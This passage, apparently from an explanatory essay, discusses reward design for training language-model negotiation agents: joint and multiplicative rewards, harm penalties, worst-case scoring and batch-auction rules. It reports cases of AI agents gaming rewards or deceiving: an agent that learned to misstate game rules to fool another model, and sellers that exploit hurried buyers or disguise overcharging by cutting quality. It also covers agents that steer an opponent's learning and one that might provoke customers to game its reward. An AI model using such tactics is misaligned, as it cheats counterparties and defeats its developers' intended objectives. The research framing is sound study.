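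Variety can slow learning, though. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of another card game, playing against the agent's current version worked better on a limited training budget than playing against earlier versions or a fixed program. A developer may also run short of situations before opponents. According to *GameSmith* (2026), earlier projects that trained language models on competitive games each used one to six hand-written games.

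A strong opponent can't make up for a badly designed reward. Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B against GPT-4.1 with a reward that included the agent's share of the surplus, which they counted as zero both when it walked away and when it accepted a loss. After an earlier stage of imitating another model's negotiations, the model, as a seller facing o3-mini, accepted losses in 0.25 percent of the deals that could not benefit both sides. After training on the reward, it did so in 6.5 percent. It could gain reward only by closing a deal, so it learned to close deals. Liu and colleagues used a reward that was negative for losses, which avoids this problem.

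### Rewards for the joint surplus

If an agent is rewarded for both sides' combined payoff, it gains nothing by taking money from the other side. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players each draw rock, paper or scissors, then divide ten coins, which are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players can't see each other's hands, but each sends one message before asking for a number of coins. If their requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests.

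If both players ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the player who values the coins less asks for nothing, the other gets all ten, worth 100, and the average is 50.

Piche and colleagues trained some agents on their own reward and others on the sum of the agents' rewards. A third group used Advantage Alignment, a method that teaches agents to return good or bad treatment. The table gives average rewards per round.

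| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint reward | Joint reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Joint reward | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Joint reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the joint reward did almost perfectly together but gave far too much to a greedy partner. A generous agent and a greedy one earned 68.1 in total, compared with 55 for two greedy agents, so the joint reward encourages an agent to let a greedy partner take the coins.

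Advantage Alignment changes the training update instead. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than expected. In simplified form, the method replaces the agent's own advantage with

own advantage now + *c* × (other player's advantage now) × (own recent advantages added together)

where *c* is a positive constant. If the agent has done well recently, the extra term reinforces actions that help the other player. If it has done badly, the term reinforces actions that hurt the other player. The agents learned to cooperate with cooperative partners and to retaliate against greedy ones. They still earned more than the unconditionally generous agents they played, so they had not stopped benefiting from other people's overgenerosity. The method was also unreliable. Two of its eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a different model, Olmo 3, failed.

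Joint rewards become harder to use as the number of agents grows. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) found that training on summed rewards stopped producing good results with more than two companies and two investors. The paper suggests this happens because each agent's effect on the total becomes hard to pick out.

A difference reward reduces this problem by giving an agent the total minus what the total would have been with a default policy in that agent's place. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) connects this quantity with the theory of cooperative games. If the default seller offers the ordinary item at 70, seller B gets 20 for raising the surplus from 60 to 80. Seller A gets nothing because its higher price creates no value. But seller C also gets 20, because a difference reward ignores how the two sides divide the money.

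A reward that multiplies the two sides' payoffs depends on how they divide the gains. In the 40/100 bargain, a price of 95 scores 55 × 5 = 275 and a price of 70 scores 30 × 30 = 900, so an agent would learn not to charge 95. A simulator that knows every payoff can calculate the highest possible product, as *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) does for agreements among several parties.

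*GTAlign* (2025) trained assistants with a multiplicative reward that combined a measure of the user's welfare with one of the model's. This produced higher total welfare than either measure alone or a weighted sum, but the result may not carry over to haggling, which is quite different from answering questions. In trade, a simple product favours an equal split even if one side did most of the work. A business that pays for a selling agent may also object to training it to give the buyer's interests as much weight as its own.

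### Removing the gain from error

A training environment can penalize harm while keeping the agent's own profit as the main reward. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent's reward is the outcome minus a weight times the rate of harm compared with a reference action. For the sellers, the reference action could be charging the competent price. The penalty has to depend on what the agent does, not only on who the buyer is, as the policy gradient calculation showed.

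The penalty also can't be the whole reward. *RLVP* (2026) reports that agents trained only on penalties never completed their tasks, whatever the random seed, because doing nothing is an easy way to avoid penalties. A seller penalised only for overcharging could likewise avoid the penalty by refusing every customer.

A seller could also get around a penalty on the price. Suppose it makes the item for 15 instead of 40, which lowers its value to the buyer from 100 to 75, and sells it at 70 to a hurried buyer who doesn't check the quality. The seller gains 55 and the buyer gains 5, the same as if it had charged 95 for the original item, but the price looks fair. The penalty should therefore compare the buyer's payoff with what a competent buyer would have got.

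The benchmark affects what the agent learns. If the developer sets the competent price at 85 when it should be 70, an agent with a large penalty will learn to charge hurried buyers 85. If the developer sets it at 60, the agent incurs a penalty for an ordinary sale at 70.

The developer could also replay the agent's offer to a competent buyer and base the reward on that buyer's response. The agent would still deal with the hurried buyer during training. Asking 95 would earn it nothing because the competent buyer would refuse, while asking 70 would earn it 30. The agent would therefore learn to ask the hurried buyer for 70, which training with competent buyers alone does not ensure. If waiting would cost the hurried buyer more than 25, the developer should give the competent buyer the same need. The competent buyer would then accept 95, and the agent would keep its profit of 55.

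*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) applies similar reasoning to an agent that can take a long path or push someone into a river to clear a shorter one. The training calculates the reward as if the person were still on the short path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing them. It takes the long path when someone is in the way but can use the short one when it is clear.

This is harder to apply to a long negotiation, since a competent buyer might have led the conversation in a different direction after the first message. The developer would have to replay the whole negotiation several times and average the results, which takes more computing power. The competent buyer may also have weaknesses, which the agent would then learn to exploit.

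If the competent benchmark buyer learns during training, a selling agent might teach it to accept higher prices. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that an agent can influence how other agents learn, steering them towards choices that increase its own reward. The developer could avoid this by keeping the buyer fixed or training it separately.

### Scoring the worst case

A worst-case score is the agent's lowest average reward from any counterparty in a chosen set. In the example, seller A scores 30, its average from competent buyers, who are its least profitable. Seller B scores 40 because it earns the same from everyone. Earning more from hurried buyers neither raises nor lowers this score, so seller C also scores 40. Safe strategies in game theory have the same limitation, since they protect a player's guaranteed payoff but still allow the player to exploit others.

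A buyer can always refuse to trade, so the developer has to include only counterparties that would accept some reasonable deal. Training an agent only on its worst case would also give it little incentive to do well with other counterparties.

Piche and colleagues note that a worst-case guarantee is not easy to define in games where both sides can gain, so they instead kept one agent fixed and trained a second to earn as much as possible against it. When the fixed agent was GPT-OSS-120B, running with low reasoning effort, the second agent learned to misstate the rules, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted its claims. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. When the fixed agent had trained with Advantage Alignment, the second agent learned to cooperate. This is good evidence that the fixed agent resists the attacks that training found, but a different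 search might find another weakness, as the repeated attacks on KataGo showed.

### Rules that remove the advantage

Market rules can also make an advantage unprofitable. Suppose public news raises the value of a share from $10.00 to $10.05 while a market maker's offer to sell at $10.01 is still in the order book. Nine fast traders try to buy at the old price as the maker tries to cancel. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so if all ten are equally fast, the maker has a one in ten chance of cancelling first. Makers have to charge everyone a wider spread to cover these losses.

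Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose that exchanges collect orders over short intervals, such as a tenth of a second, and match each batch at a single price. The maker would have time to cancel. If it didn't, the nine buyers would have to outbid one another, pushing the price towards $10.05. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* describes this as moving competition from speed to price.

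Before this change, the winner can gain even when the maker has made no error. Someone has to lose the race, and a competent maker can lose it, so replacing the maker wouldn't remove the gain. A rule change can therefore remove a reward that comes from neither good judgement nor the other side's mistakes.

Ordinary trading records show who won a race but not who lost. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, to identify the losers too. The data covered 43 trading days in 2015 and 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Each FTSE 100 stock had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and made up about a fifth of trading volume.

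The average race was worth only about half a price tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change), but races accounted for about a third of price impact and the effective spread. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost traders about 0.5 basis points, or $5 on a $100,000 trade, and that eliminating them would lower the cost of liquidity by 17 percent. Worldwide, races in share trading are worth about $5 billion a year. These estimates come from a continuous market, not from an exchange that had switched to batch auctions.

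A tenth of a second is at least 10,000 times longer than the typical race, so batching would make tiny differences in speed almost worthless. It would not help people who overpay for days at a time, such as those who bought Yes in the market on Jeff Bezos and the Super Bowl.

A similar rule might help the AI shoppers that favoured the first proposal they received. A marketplace could collect proposals for a minute and show them together in random order, so restaurants would gain nothing by answering first. Bansal and colleagues' simulator is open source, so other researchers could test this.

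Other rules are meant to make skilful bargaining unnecessary. An auction is strategy-proof if bidding one's true value is always the best choice, so even a naive bidder can do well by being honest. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two language models in the same strategy-proof auction. One behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts, while the other hardly did. A strategy-proof rule therefore doesn't ensure that every model will bid honestly.

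*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) gives the task of working out a deal to a neutral model that learns both sides' interests from a short conversation and never bargains for either. A weak negotiator is then at less of a disadvantage. But someone who exaggerates their needs to the model might get a better deal.

Rules like these change which strategies are profitable in one market, but they may not change how the agent behaves in others. An agent trained only in batch auctions has no reason to learn to race, but it also gets no practice in holding back where racing is profitable.

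### Practice with weak and hostile counterparties

An agent that trains only with competent, honest counterparties may deal badly with incompetent or dishonest ones. Such mistakes can be expensive, as when Opus 4.8 paid fraudulent wholesalers, though this kind of training may not have caused those payments. The agent also needs to practice with confused customers, at least so that it learns to explain an offer clearly.

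*Loyal Agents* (2026) trains agents to protect the person they work for when the other side may take advantage of what it knows. Its main models trained against Qwen3.5-35B, and the researchers then tested them against Claude Haiku 4.5, which played no part in their training. In another comparison, agents trained against Qwen3.5-35B did better than agents trained against Haiku, but both faced Qwen3.5-35B in the test, which gave an advantage to the agents that had trained against it.

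A developer could keep every kind of counterparty in training but calculate the reward differently for each. With a weak or hurried buyer, the agent would earn what a competent buyer with the same needs would have paid. With a fraudulent supplier, the agent would bear its actual losses, since being cheated may reflect its own mistakes. The simulator would use the counterparty's type to calculate the reward without revealing it to the agent, which would have to work it out.

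None of the training environments described here combines rewards in this way, and doing so could create a new loophole. If the developer also lets the agent keep everything it wins from a hostile counterparty, as a reward for defending itself, the agent might provoke an ordinary customer into making threats so that the customer is treated as hostile and the agent keeps the whole profit. The developer could prevent this by setting each counterparty's type before the negotiation starts.
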